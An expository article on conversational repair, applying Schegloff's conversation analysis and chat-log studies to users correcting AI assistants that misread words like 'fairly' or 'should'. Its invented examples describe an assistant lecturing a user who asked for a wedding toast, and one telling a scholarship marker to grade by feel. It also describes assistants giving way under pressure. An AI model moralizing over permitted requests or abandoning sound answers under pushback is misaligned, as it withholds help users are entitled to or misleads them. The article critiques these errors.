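# Conversational repair after an AI assistant misreads a normative instruction

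## Normative instructions and how conversation repairs a misreading

Conversational repair is how people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding one another. For example, a speaker may break off to find a better word, or a listener may ask "Who?" Sociologists in the field of conversation analysis have described these practices since the 1970s, using recordings of everyday talk. People now also need repair when they type requests to AI assistants. If a user can tell from an answer that the assistant misread the request, the user has to decide what to do about it.

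A *normative instruction* is a request whose wording involves evaluation or obligation, with words such as "fair", "right", "proper" or "should". "Mark these fairly" is one, and "make it shorter" is not. These instructions are open to their own kind of misreading because an assistant can take the evaluative word either as a report of what the user wants (the *preference reading*) or as a reference to a norm that holds regardless of what the user wants (the *standard reading*).

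"Keep it respectful" can express a user's own preference or refer to a standard set by others. A tenant drafting a complaint to a landlord she has known for years may only want a mild tone. If the draft comes out too mild, she can ask for something sharper, and nobody can tell her she is wrong. A clerk drafting a letter to a judge may type the same words and mean the forms of courtesy the court expects. He may find those forms silly, he may not know all of them, and he can be mistaken about whether a draft observes them. His requirement still applies if he stops caring about it, whereas the tenant's lapses if she stops caring about the tone.

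The clerk also wants a respectful letter, since people who invoke a standard generally want it applied. The readings differ over what determines whether the letter is respectful, and so over where an assistant should look when it is unsure. It can ask the tenant whether her letter is respectful, but for the clerk's letter it needs to know the conventions of the court.

The user should not be blamed for loose drafting here. Emanuel Schegloff, a sociologist and one of the founders of conversation analysis, argued in *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition* (1991) that natural language can tolerate ambiguous expressions because hearers can deal with problems of understanding when they arise. He was writing about words and sentences in general. If he was right, people will keep typing "keep it respectful" without saying which sense they intend, and will count on clarifying it if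 the assistant misreads them.

### Two errors

Suppose a user needs a toast for a brother's second wedding. The user writes that it should be short and should leave out his first marriage. The assistant warns that the omission may be dishonest and hurtful. The user answers, "I'm not asking whether I should. I'm asking for a toast."

The user's "should" described the toast, but the assistant responded as if it raised a question about the user's conduct. This is *moralizing*, which means passing moral judgement on, or making moral demands about, something the user only stated as a preference. Moralizing goes further than mistaking a preference for a standard. An assistant that made only that mistake might needlessly consult a book of wedding etiquette, which would waste time but wouldn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

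Suppose a user on a scholarship committee asks for help marking essays fairly and mentions that a neighbour's son wrote one of them. The assistant says to weight the essays however feels right. "No," the user replies, "I mean fair to the applicants, by the published criteria." The assistant has made the opposite error, *dismissing a standard*, by treating a norm the user invoked as a matter of taste or comfort. The user mentioned the neighbour's son as a reason to distrust their own feelings about the essays, but the assistant told them to rely on those feelings.

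A lecture is hard to overlook, but "However feels right" sounds obliging, and a user with less firm ideas about marking might have accepted it as permission. That would have harmed the other applicants, who are not in the conversation to object.

### What counts as repair

In both exchanges the user's second message is a *correction*, a turn that shows the assistant it misread the instruction. The assistant's next turn is the *response to the correction*. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), the article that set out the study of repair, makes a few distinctions that help classify the user's move.

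In conversation analysis, the *trouble source* is the stretch of talk that a repair addresses. In the wedding toast example, it is the user's original request, even though nothing was wrong with that request. The assistant's lecture annoyed the user, but the user's repair goes back to the request and says what sort of request it was.

Repair does not require a mistake. Schegloff and colleagues preferred the word "repair" to "correction" because "correction" commonly suggests replacing a wrong item with a right one. In their recordings, a woman stops mid-sentence to search for a schoolmate's name and then finds it, without replacing anything she has said. Elsewhere, a cosmetics saleswoman makes a grammatical slip, and neither she nor her customer repairs it. They concluded that any piece of talk can in principle become a trouble source.

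They also separated *initiation*, marking that there is trouble, from the repair's outcome, which is *completion* or failure. One person can initiate a repair and another complete it. A man who can recall only the surname "Watts" initiates a repair by saying that the first name escapes him, and his listener completes it by supplying "Dan". In a therapy group, a member asks whether Al is there that day, and the therapist says yes. Another member's surprised "He is?" initiates a repair, and the therapist completes it by saying that Al *was* there. The speaker can also do both, as the woman did with the schoolmate's name, and so can the listener, as when a friend says his group was "playing around" and the listener offers "fooling around" instead.

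By this scheme, the users in the two invented exchanges initiate and complete the repair themselves, and they are repairing their own talk. *Third position repair* (Mostovaia and Pfeiffer 2023), an encyclopedia entry on this type of repair, accordingly classes it as self-initiated self-repair. The user goes back over their own words to set the assistant right, so this is self-repair even though it may seem odd to call it that.

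Following Schegloff, the same entry divides the misunderstandings that such repairs address into misread references and misread actions. The wedding toast is a misread action because the assistant treated a request for a text as a request for advice. The scholarship essays are closer to a misread reference because the user and the assistant differ over what "fairly" refers to.

### The positions from first to fourth

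Conversation analysts sort repairs by where they begin relative to the trouble source. The 1977 article described a three-turn space in which nearly all repairs start. In *Repair after Next Turn*, Schegloff (1992) added a fourth position.

The speaker can deal with trouble in *first position*, during the turn that contains it or just afterwards, and the listener can do so in *second position*, in the next turn. One of Schegloff's recordings shows both kinds of repair on the same phrase. Marcia tells her ex-husband Tony that their son is flying home instead of driving because the soft top of his car was "ripped off". The phrase could mean that someone tore it, so she immediately adds that somebody helped themselves. Tony is still not quite sure, so he checks by saying "Stolen", and she confirms it.

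If the scholarship user had written "mark these fairly, by which I mean by the published criteria", that would have been a repair in first position. The assistant could have asked "Fair by which criteria?" as a repair in second position.

If nobody starts a repair in either position, the listener gives an ordinary answer based on how he understood the words. The original speaker's chance to correct a misreading revealed by that answer is called *third position*. For example, a press officer in a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters on a map. She tells him that she means the roads, and he says "Oh!" and begins again with the roads. Both invented corrections are third-position repairs, which people build from a few recurring parts.

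In *fourth position*, the listener discovers their own misunderstanding. A visiting researcher asks the receptionist at his institute whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk, thinking he wants to check a date. He then asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall. "Oh, you want one," she says. His second question made no sense on her first reading, so she realized her mistake without being told. Schegloff had only a handful of such cases, because people have caught most problems by this stage, and he advised being especially cautious about drawing conclusions from them.

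The scholarship exchange could have gone that way too. The user might have ignored the remark about feelings and asked which of the published criteria should count most. That question would make little sense if the essays were to be marked by feel. An assistant that noticed this would go back to the first request, say it now understood that the essays were to be marked against the criteria, and give a new answer.

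A repair's position can differ from its turn number. A colonel telephones the manager of a truck yard and reaches his son, who has the same name. They exchange greetings and names smoothly, and the boy realises the mistake only when the colonel asks about requests for trucks: "Oh you want my daddy." He is in fourth position, but in the sixth turn counting from the colonel's first "Phil!" A third position repair can come later still. In one radio call, a page and a half of transcript separates a remark about young people who rob from the host's reply that shows he took it to cover serious crime, and the caller then corrects him. The correction is in third position because it follows the turn in which the misreading came to light. In a long session with an assistant, a user may likewise ask at the outset for everything to be "appropriate" and find out much later, from a particular draft, what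 the assistant took that to mean.

A repair in third or fourth position gives the listener another chance to answer the original turn. The engineer answers the press officer's question again, this time about roads. After "I'm asking for a toast", the fitting next turn is a toast. Schegloff called these positions the last defence of shared understanding that the structure of conversation provides. Later, people can discover a misunderstanding only if the subject happens to come up again.

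### Why the reply reveals the reading

The scholarship user could not have known how the assistant had understood "fairly" until it answered. Speakers mostly respond to what someone has just said, and in doing so they unintentionally show how they understood it. Schegloff's example is the reply "Fine" to "How are you?" The person replying shows that he thought the other speaker had finished, that he heard a question, and that he thought it called for a brief report on himself rather than a long story. In the same way, "however feels right" shows a preference reading of "fairly", although the assistant was giving marking advice, not explaining how it had interpreted the word.

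A user can tell from a reply how the assistant read a normative instruction only if another reading would have produced a noticeably different reply. If the assistant had returned a column of marks with no explanation, the user could not have told whether it had applied the criteria or relied on a general impression of good prose. A mild letter to the landlord would look much the same whether the assistant was following the tenant's wishes or its own idea of good manners. Some misreadings will therefore go unnoticed because the reply happens to fit both readings.

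The user also has to work out what went wrong. In another of Schegloff's radio calls, a man with a suspended driving licence mentions that he works in a driving school. The host wrongly assumes he is an instructor and, puzzled that an instructor would have no licence, asks what he does there. The caller doesn't see the host's assumption, so he can't correct it. He says "Excuse me?" and the host repeats the question. A user who asked for a toast and got a warning about honesty may be just as baffled at first, and type "What?" before they can say what the assistant got wrong.

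A speaker who notices a misunderstanding may still let it go. In one phone call, a woman asks her sister whether the sister's husband had not gone golfing. The sister takes the question to be about herself and complains that she cannot go out in a boat for a long time. The first woman sympathises, then asks about the husband as if for the first time. As Schegloff pointed out, the absence of a repair therefore does not prove that the listener understood.

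### The preference for self-correction and the frequency of repair

Across these positions, speakers put their own talk right far more often than other people do it for them. Schegloff and colleagues call this the preference for self-correction. They use "preference" as a technical term for the way conversation is organised, and make no claim about what the participants would like. (It has nothing to do with the preference reading of an instruction.)

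Several features of talk produce this pattern. The speaker has the first opportunity to make a repair and usually takes it. Listeners rarely interrupt to start one. They wait for the turn to end, and often a little longer, which gives the speaker another chance. When they step in, they mostly point to the trouble and leave the speaker to fix it, even if they plainly know the answer. In one recording, Ken says that someone likes "that waiter over there", Al asks "Wait-er?", and Ken replies "Waitress, sorry." Listeners who make the correction themselves tend to hedge it or make a joke of it. The paper notes one apparent exception, based on limited data: adults seem to correct children more freely, and perhaps anyone who is still learning.

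This suggests that an assistant unsure of a normative word should identify what it is unsure about and let the user resolve it. The user is best placed to know whether "fairly" meant the published criteria, but can be wrong about whether a given mark is fair by those criteria.

Questions of that kind are common between people, and quick. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports on 48.5 hours of filmed conversation among families and friends in twelve languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. Listeners signalled trouble 2,053 times, about once every 1.4 minutes. Some signals were open, such as "Huh?", some were narrower, such as "Who?", and some offered an interpretation for the speaker to confirm, such as "She had a boy?" People tended to choose the most specific signal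 they could. On average, the signal and the solution together were no longer than the single utterance they repaired.

The figure of 1.4 minutes covers only repairs that a listener initiates. It excludes speakers correcting their own sentences and third position repair, the type in both invented exchanges. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, gives it as the rate of repair in general, which must happen at least that often. Schegloff's account implies that people misread one another and find out a turn later much less often than listeners initiate repair, since people deal with most problems of understanding sooner.

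None of these recordings involved an assistant. Schegloff's account was of ordinary conversation, and he warned that repair may be organised differently in other settings, citing research that found no third position repair in employment interviews. In typed exchanges on the discussion site Reddit, people often initiate repairs and often leave them uncompleted, according to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*. Abbaschian, citing a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, reports that people are less likely to initiate repair when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. If that still holds for today's assistants, a user's silence after an unwanted lecture is even weaker evidence that the assistant understood them than a friend's silence would be.

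## How users show that the assistant has misread them

Schegloff found four recurring parts in the third-position repairs he recorded. The speaker opens with a small word, usually "no", accepts what the other person has just said, rejects the misunderstanding, and then makes the repair itself, which usually begins with "I mean". Any part can be missing, but those that appear nearly always come in that order. Each part gives an assistant different information about what it got wrong.

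### The four components

The opening "no" signals that the speaker is about to interrupt the conversation for a repair. Some speakers say it two or three times, and some say "oh" or "well" instead. Schegloff gave two reasons for thinking that this "no" does not express disagreement. The rest of the turn revises the speaker's own earlier words, not the other person's, and people who disagree do not ordinarily put the "no" first. On this account, the "no" in the scholarship user's "No, I mean fair to the applicants" signals that the user is going back to clarify "fairly", not disputing the assistant's views on marking.

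Acceptance is the rarest part. It occurs almost only when the listener has heard the first turn as a complaint and answered with an apology or an excuse. For example, Bonnie calls Jim to invite him to a New Year's Eve party at short notice, and he won't commit. She says it is bugging her that so many people keep saying maybe, and he says he is sorry. "No, that's okay," she replies, and adds that she understands because the party was a late idea. She accepts the apology before explaining that she had nothing to complain about, because the explanation removes the reason for the apology.

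Users will need to say that they aren't complaining when an assistant mistakes an instruction for a complaint and apologises. Suppose a user reads a draft job reference and writes that it "should be fairer to Tom", and the assistant apologises at length for its bias. The user might answer, "That's all right, I'm not complaining, I just want his second job in there."

The speaker rejects the interpretation that the listener's reply revealed, commonly in one of three forms. In "I don't mean X", X is something the listener wrongly thought the speaker was talking about. In "I'm not X-ing", it is an action the listener wrongly thought the speaker was performing. "That's not what I mean" leaves the error unnamed. In one recording, a woman tells a friend not to prepare anything for her visit, hears from the answer that the friend has taken this the wrong way, and says only that she doesn't mean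 that. Schegloff thought that speakers who leave the error unnamed usually understand what went wrong but have trouble describing it.

The repair proper is the part that speakers are least likely to leave out. Occasionally they just repeat the original words more clearly. Far more often they say "I mean" and do one or more of four things:

- *Contrast* sets the right reading against the wrong one, as when the press officer told the engineer that she meant the roads.
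- *Reformulation* puts the same thing in other words. A radio host asks a caller with a phobia of bridges what the caller is afraid of, gets nowhere, and asks what kind of fear it is.
- *Specification* offers particular cases that the first wording covered. The same host goes on to ask whether the caller is afraid of driving off the edge or of getting hit.
- *Explanation* gives the circumstances behind the original words. A caller who suddenly finds himself on air says "oh boy", and the host laughs at his apparent enthusiasm. The caller explains that he had been listening to the commercial and was confused for a minute.

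Users can repair a misreading of a normative word in all four ways. After "mark these fairly", a user could contrast ("I mean by the criteria, not by feel"), reformulate ("I mean impartially"), specify ("I mean the same penalty for everyone who went over the word limit") or explain ("I know one of the families"). The explanation leaves the assistant the most to work out, because it gives the user's reason for wanting fairness but not what fairness requires.

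People who were joking can also respond to a misreading by saying something like "I was just kidding", without "I mean", and dropping the subject. A user who jokingly asks an assistant whether it would be wrong to feed the dog off the wedding china may do the same after getting a serious answer.

Schegloff had evidence that speakers work to keep the parts in order. When the host takes the caller's remarks about petty vandalism to be about serious crime, the caller says "But I mean", stops, inserts "I don't mean these people who're committing major crimes", and then starts again with "I mean". When the order changes, there is usually a reason in the immediate conversation. Kathy teases two dinner guests for dressing up, and one asks whether she doesn't recognise his uniform. She replies, "Yes. No, I meant Frieda." If she had said "no" first, it would have answered his question.

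A typed correction will not show these false starts, because users can rearrange a message before they send it. The form of a correction may also depend on how well the user knows the language. *When ChatGPT gets it wrong* (2026) examines this in 30 Korean learners of English at three proficiency levels, whose spoken role-plays with ChatGPT-4 totaled over twelve hours.

### The form "I'm not X-ing"

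In a group therapy session for teenagers, the therapist, Dan, says that one of the boys, Al, tends to pull one or two others onto his side as part of a "power drive". Roger takes this as an attack on his friend and says that he does the same. Dan answers, "Yeah. I'm not criticizing," and suggests that they just talk.

Roger understood every word of Dan's remark, including who Al was and what pulling people in meant, but he misunderstood what Dan was doing by making it. No word in the remark stood for that action, so Dan couldn't correct Roger with "I don't mean X". He had to name the action himself, and since it was supposedly his own, the natural form is a first-person verb, as in "I'm not criticizing", "I'm not complaining" or "I'm not asking you to come". With this form, the speaker tells the listener what the listener took him to be doing, and that he was doing something else.

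The toast user's correction has this form. The user first says "I'm not asking whether I should", rejecting the assistant's misreading of the request as one for moral advice. The user then makes the repair itself with "I'm asking for a toast", a contrast without the usual "I mean". Saying "I don't mean 'should'" would not have helped, because the user did mean "should" and the assistant had not mistaken it for another word.

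The toast user also leaves out the opening "no". Schegloff noticed the same omission in Dan's turn and explained that "No" could have sounded like a rejection of Roger's show of solidarity, which came just before. The toast user is replying to a warning that the toast may be dishonest, so "No" could sound like "No, it isn't" and start an argument about the first marriage. The user leaves out an acceptance too, as one would expect, because the assistant heard a question and not a complaint.

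The scholarship user says, "No, I mean fair to the applicants, by the published criteria." "No" opens the repair, and the rest is the repair proper, which specifies to whom the marking should be fair and how fairness should be measured. The user leaves out a rejection, such as "I don't mean by feel", which would have identified the mistake directly. Schegloff remarked in a footnote that leaving out the rejection can give a correction the air of "be that as it may", and the user indeed doesn't mention "however feels right". The assistant therefore has to compare its own reply with the correction to see what it got wrong.

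A dismissal can also show that the assistant misread what the user was trying to do. If the assistant had taken the request as a plea for reassurance and answered that the user was surely fair-minded, the user could have said, "I'm not asking to be reassured."

The objection "I didn't ask for a lecture" gives the assistant less information than a statement of what the user did ask for. It shows that the lecturing was unwelcome, but the assistant still has to work out what the request was.

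### A working list of signals

Many users will not express themselves so clearly. The table below lists other signals they may give, either instead or as well. Nobody has tested this working list on a large collection of conversations. A signal is explicit if anyone reading the message would know that the previous reply had missed the point, and indirect if the assistant has to infer this.

| After which error | What the user does | Example | Type | What else it could mean |
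|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moralizing | Says they wanted no lecture | "I didn't ask for a lecture." | Explicit | The user did raise the moral question and dislikes the answer |
| Moralizing | Repeats the request without the word that triggered the lecture | "Write a short toast. Leave out his first marriage." | Indirect | The user wants a second attempt, or has changed the request |
| Moralizing | Adds credentials or reasons | "He asked me to leave it out." | Indirect | The user accepts that the moral question matters and is answering it |
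| Moralizing | Leaves | No further message | Indirect | The user has what they needed, or something interrupted them |
| Dismissing a standard | Names the standard again | "By the published criteria, I mean." | Explicit | The user is adding a requirement that was not in the first request |
| Dismissing a standard | Asks for a verdict | "So is 14 a fair mark for this one?" | Indirect | The user wants a second opinion, or is testing the assistant |
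| Dismissing a standard | Rejects "it's up to you" | "It isn't up to me." | Explicit | The user wants to hand over a decision that really is theirs |

Reasons and credentials are the easiest of these to misjudge. "He asked me to leave it out" may be an explanation of what kind of request it was, or a defence by a user who feels accused. If the assistant assumes it is a defence, it will start judging whether the brother's wishes are a good enough excuse, and will answer the user's correction of its first lecture with a second one.

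Rephrasing the request without "should" hides the error in a different way. The assistant writes the toast and appears to have understood, but the user has given it an easier instruction. It may misread "should" again the next time the user types it.

People who ask for a verdict often already have a view. The scholarship user may be fairly sure that 14 is too generous for the neighbour's son and may want to see whether the assistant will apply the criteria if pressed. The message looks like just another question, but replying "What do you think?" would politely dismiss the user again.

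### What close readings of conversations have found

Most of the detailed evidence on how users signal trouble to chatbots comes from small collections of conversations that researchers have read line by line. *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations* is based on 21 chat transcripts from various kinds of work. Its taxonomy has six types of repair initiator: errors, dissatisfactions, apologies, shortcomings, implicit signals and contextualization. It also distinguishes between incremental repairs, repairs that establish common ground and repairs that validate an answer.

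Several entries in the table roughly match these categories. "I didn't ask for a lecture" expresses dissatisfaction, a quietly reworded request is an implicit signal, and "He asked me to leave it out" supplies context. This supports including indirect signals alongside open complaints. But 21 transcripts are too few to show how common any of these signals is, and the categories cover all kinds of trouble, from wrong facts to awkward style.

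In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) analysed 24 conversations in which users responded to a chatbot's factual errors over several turns. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Some users stated what they knew to be true, bluntly or with hedges, and some withheld it. Others tested the system by asking about something they already knew, or asked why the error had happened ("Did you hallucinate?"). A few complained directly. The user quoted in the title had received a string of wrong links to a laptop support page.

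That complaint is explicit, but it doesn't help the chatbot find the right link. Requests with known answers, by contrast, look like ordinary questions, but the user has a particular answer in mind and will judge the chatbot by it. The scholarship user's "So is 14 a fair mark?" could be one of these. Erdal found the conversations by searching for users' statements of trouble and for runs of apologies from the chatbot, so the collection is unlikely to include users who noticed an error and said nothing.

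An earlier study, *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Pei and colleagues, 2025), examined how users morally correct AI companions, the chatbots that some people treat as friends or partners. The researchers collected 77 posts from seven social media platforms in which users complained of discriminatory remarks by their companions. They also interviewed 20 experienced users, who tried to correct a biased companion while thinking aloud. The users had seven strategies, including gentle persuasion, reasoning and anger.

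Like the scholarship user, these users were holding the companion to a standard, but they were objecting to what it had said, and in most cases it had not misread an instruction. All 20 interviewees had already tried to correct a companion and had posted about it, so the study shows the range of methods among persistent people but provides little evidence about everyone else. Fan and colleagues also found that users thought of the companion as a machine, a baby, or a "cosplayer" whose bias came from its role-play settings. Someone who blames the settings might well change them without ever typing a correction.

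### How often users correct an assistant

Larger studies have counted corrections in public chat logs. Their results differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest count. It used the language model GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. Of all messages, 26.51 percent were classified as renewed attempts with feedback, 4.77 percent as bare repetitions of the prompt, and 1.25 percent as praise. Opening requests, which had no earlier reply to respond to, made up 27.07 percent. Renewed attempts with feedback were about 36 percent of the remaining messages, and their share rose to 83.15 percent after the fifth turn.

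This category is much wider than correction in the sense used here. It includes users who refine a prompt or add a detail after a good answer, as well as requests like "Could you provide more details?" Its share may also be high late in conversations simply because people who are content with an answer have little reason to send a sixth message about it.

Hand labelling produced still higher figures. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In their random sample of 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second user messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards. The other 75 conversations came from LMSYS, a collection in which people were trying out and comparing models. An earlier team had already labelled feedback in these 75, so this sample cannot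 be used to estimate how common feedback is in LMSYS as a whole.

Nearly all the feedback was negative. The study divides negative feedback into rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, and asking for missing information. The toast user who drops "should" without comment is rephrasing, while "No, I mean by the published criteria" points out an error and says how to fix it. Even with written guidelines, the labellers agreed only moderately on these finer distinctions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement).

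*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) has the definition closest to third position repair. It defines a repair as a direct correction of a misunderstanding, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python." GPT-4o-mini labelled logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. On average, 18 percent of users' turns were repairs and another 5 percent reformulated an earlier request. In MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant, the figures were 3 and 4 percent.

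The 18 percent repair rate is hard to reconcile with two other statements in the same paper, which puts the chance that a WildChat turn deals with trouble of any sort at 0.12 and describes restarted sessions, at 10.7 percent, as more frequent than repairs. Shaikh and colleagues also warn that differences between the collections make direct comparison difficult. The gap between people talking to a chatbot and people talking to a person is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

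That study also found that assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns. Its example of a repair that follows is a user who wants only the story. A toast with a sermon attached would draw a similar correction. After a user had dealt with trouble in one turn, the chance that they would do so again in the next rose from 0.12 to 0.30. An assistant that has just received a correction should therefore expect that its next reply may miss as well.

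None of these studies separately counted how often users corrected an assistant for moralizing or for dismissing standards, so the frequency of either correction is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that outright refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere. This suggests that refusals cause only a small part of the complaints in these logs. It does not show how many complaints lectures cause, since an assistant can lecture a user and still do what they asked.

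Counts based on key phrases would miss many relevant corrections. *PersonaForge* (2026), a study of simulated users, identifies explicit corrections in real sessions by matching expressions such as "wrong", "try again", "you missed" and "not what I meant". The users in both running examples correct the assistant openly without using any of these expressions. Labelling by a language model can also miss feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only about 36 percent of what Liu and colleagues had marked by hand. Most of the LMSYS conversations in that study were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, so users of current assistants may have different things to correct.

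### What a user's silence shows

Silence after a reply goes with success more often than not, but some users also say nothing after a failure. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study in which people reported on their own conversations with language models, participants called 12.0 percent of single-message conversations failures, against 30.0 percent of those with follow-ups. Since 38.5 percent of the conversations had no follow-up, these figures imply that about one in five reported failures occurred where the participant never sent a second message, so the assistant received no signal that anything was wrong.

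Participants can only report failures that they notice. One participant sent 16 follow-ups, described the answers as helpful but inaccurate about a tenth of the time, and rated the conversation four out of five. An assistant that dismisses a standard may well get a good rating too, if the user was glad to be told that marking by feel was fine.

People may also hold back corrections because they are talking to a machine, as Corti and Gillespie found in 2016. According to Abbaschian's account of that study, people worked hardest to reach common ground when the situation most resembled talking face to face with another person. Such reluctance can coexist with the high repair rates that Shaikh and colleagues found in chatbot logs, because a reluctant user will still make many corrections if the assistant keeps going wrong, and the logs cannot show how many errors the same user let pass. Everyday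 use of assistants may have reduced this reluctance since 2016.

Leaving is equally hard to interpret. In WildChat, 10.7 percent of sessions counted as restarts, which began with a reworded or corrected version of a request from the previous half hour. In the original session, these users seemed to have left. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that in students' chats with ChatGPT, messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest predictors that a user would not continue. This is only a correlation, and users with hard problems may both complain more and give up sooner, but it suggests that an assistant may get only one plain correction before the user leaves.

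An assistant also can't take the absence of praise as a bad sign, since hardly anyone praises a chatbot. Praise is unreliable too, because users in the logs that Liu and colleagues examined sometimes praised a model for agreeing to an improper request. Simulated users can't replace these observations. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS with simulated ones, and found that the simulated users gave far more positive feedback and volunteered more about themselves. The real users wrote about 150 words over seven turns, which leaves little room to explain what they meant by "fairly".

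An assistant can learn more from the user's next step than from silence. If the scholarship user comes back with a mark and a reason taken from the criteria, the assistant can see which reading the user holds, even without a correction. If the user gives only a mark, the assistant still can't tell.

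## Deciding whether the user was misunderstood or disagrees

An assistant can't tell from the word "No" alone whether it misread the user's request or the user disagrees with its reply. Schegloff observed that the "no" of a third position repair refers to the speaker's own earlier words, whereas a disagreement is about the other person's. A user who types "No, I mean fair to the applicants" is explaining the request, so the assistant should answer it again. A user who types "No, that isn't fair to the applicants" is disputing the reply, which the assistant should change only if the user has a point.

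An assistant that mistakes a user's explanation of what they meant for an attack on its answer may start *digging in* (keeping or defending a misreading after a warranted correction). If it mistakes a complaint for an explanation, it may start *giving way* (abandoning a sound answer only because the user pushed).

### What the user is working on

Small opening words such as "no" are poor evidence of whether a user disagrees or was misunderstood. Schegloff (2001) noted in *Getting serious* that people, including researchers, often take an opening "no" for disagreement, although speakers often disagree without saying it. "No" also has other uses, such as showing that a joke is over. In one recording, Ava describes her college timetable, and Bee, who takes adult education classes, jokes that she herself goes in late every day. After Ava laughs, Bee says "No" and explains that her early class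 that day is at half past four.

"I mean" is also an unreliable sign that the listener misunderstood. In *Third Turn Repair*, Schegloff quotes a speaker who says that a man is going to make his own paintings, hears "Mm hmm", and adds "or I mean his own frames". The speaker had said "paintings" by mistake, so the listener hadn't misunderstood anything.

The same article contains a better clue, which is whether the speaker actually said what they are now rejecting. When speakers correct their own wording, they reject something they said, as when a woman who says she read a story "today" changes it to "not today, maybe yesterday". When they correct a misunderstanding with "I don't mean X", they haven't said X themselves but are attributing it to the listener. An assistant can therefore look for X in the user's earlier messages. If a user who asked for fair marking types "I don't mean by feel",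 only the assistant has mentioned feel, and it has probably misread the request. If the user types "I don't mean fairly, I mean generously", they are replacing their own word.

Sometimes X appears in neither place. A caller to a radio show says that he had "a very good time" in the army, the host says "Mm hm", and the caller adds that it was nothing lewd. Schegloff allowed that the host might have said "Mm hm" with a leer, in which case the caller was correcting him. Otherwise, the caller was only guarding against a misunderstanding. Users may also reject a reading that they only suspect the assistant has made.

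### Four kinds of apparent correction

A message that looks like a correction can be any of the following. The examples all come after a reply about marking scholarship essays.

| Kind | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The assistant read the request in a way the user did not mean | "I mean by the published criteria." |
| Objection | The assistant read the request correctly, and the user disputes the answer | "Two marks off for one missing footnote is too harsh." |
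| New or changed request | The user now wants something else | "Forget the marks, just write comments." |
| Recasting | The user redescribes the first request to get a different answer | "When I said to put him top, I wanted an example of biased marking." |

Only a message about a misunderstanding is a correction in the strict sense. To sort a message, an assistant can work through these steps in order:

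1. State how the previous reply read the request.
2. Find what the user rejects. If it comes from the user's own earlier message, the user has probably changed the request.
3. Otherwise, add the new message to the first request and reread the reply. If the reply would still be a sound answer, the user is objecting to it.
4. If the reply no longer fits, ask whether the first request could have carried the meaning the user now gives it. If it could, treat the message as reporting a misunderstanding. If it could not, the user has changed the request or is recasting it. Suspect a recasting if the user presents the new meaning as the original one and it would remove the assistant's reason for its first answer.

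In the toast example, the assistant read "should" as a question about the user's conduct, but the original message could easily have meant that the toast should be short. The user rejects the question about conduct, which only the assistant raised, and clarifies, "I'm asking for a toast." A warning about honesty doesn't answer that request, so the user is reporting a misunderstanding.

The fourth step relies on Schegloff's remark that misunderstandings "are not randomly wrong". One can usually see how the same words led to both readings. The engineer in the civil defence headquarters pointed out shelters when the press officer meant roads, and could have confused the two because both can be open or closed. If nobody could have read the user's first message to mean what the user now says, the assistant should consider the other explanations.

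Users also change requests without claiming that anyone misread them. Some readers thought the researcher who wanted a wall calendar was making a repair when he asked the receptionist whether she had one that hangs on the wall. Schegloff replied that the researcher had worded this as a follow-up request, without "No, I mean". A user who asks for "a version with just the toast" is doing much the same. The assistant can supply it at once, though it should still notice that its first version contained something the user didn't want.

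### Cases that are hard to sort

Some users describe an objection as a misunderstanding. Suppose a committee member asks whether 14 is a fair mark by the published criteria, and the assistant says it is two marks too high because the essay cites no sources. The user replies, "You're not understanding me. I want to be fair to him." Even with this added to the first request, 14 is still too high by the criteria, so the assistant understood the user, who doesn't like the answer.

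Svennevig (2008), in *Trying the easiest solution first in other-initiation of repair*, found that listeners who have trouble with what someone has said prefer to try the least serious diagnosis first. They often treat a problem of understanding or acceptability as a problem of hearing, and raise the real difficulty only later. Nobody mishears a typed reply, so "you misunderstood me" may be the mildest complaint available to a user who finds the reply unacceptable. This extends Svennevig's result, since he studied listeners querying another person's talk, not speakers correcting a misreading of their own.

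His finding applies more directly to a user who reads a verdict and types only "What?" In Svennevig's material, people who received such queries sometimes anticipated a deeper problem and explained or modified what they had said. An assistant can safely explain its verdict, but if it modifies the verdict, it concedes before the user has given any reason.

Other users appear to disagree but have been misunderstood. Schegloff describes a radio call from the late 1960s in which the host and a caller discuss withdrawing from Vietnam and begin comparing it with Korea. The caller says that American troops are "there" for the United Nations. He means Korea, but the host thinks he means Vietnam and asks where he got "that cockeyed idea". The caller opens one reply with "No" and says the host is wrong, and by the end they are almost shouting.

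The caller rings back later in the programme with a page reference from the 1968 *World Almanac*. When the caller reads out the entry, the host realises they have been talking about different countries. He apologises and says this was why he had been arguing. Each man had assumed the other was ignorant or bad-tempered.

When a user seems confidently wrong about something easy to check, an assistant should find out whether it and the user are talking about the same thing before it argues. A user who insists that the criteria allow essays without sources may be reading last year's criteria.

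A user who says "I was only joking" may have made a joke that the assistant missed, or may be backing away from something they meant seriously. In Schegloff's example, Ava asks whether her friend Bee got a parking place that morning. Bee takes the question seriously and asks where. Ava says she was just kidding, and they talk about something else.

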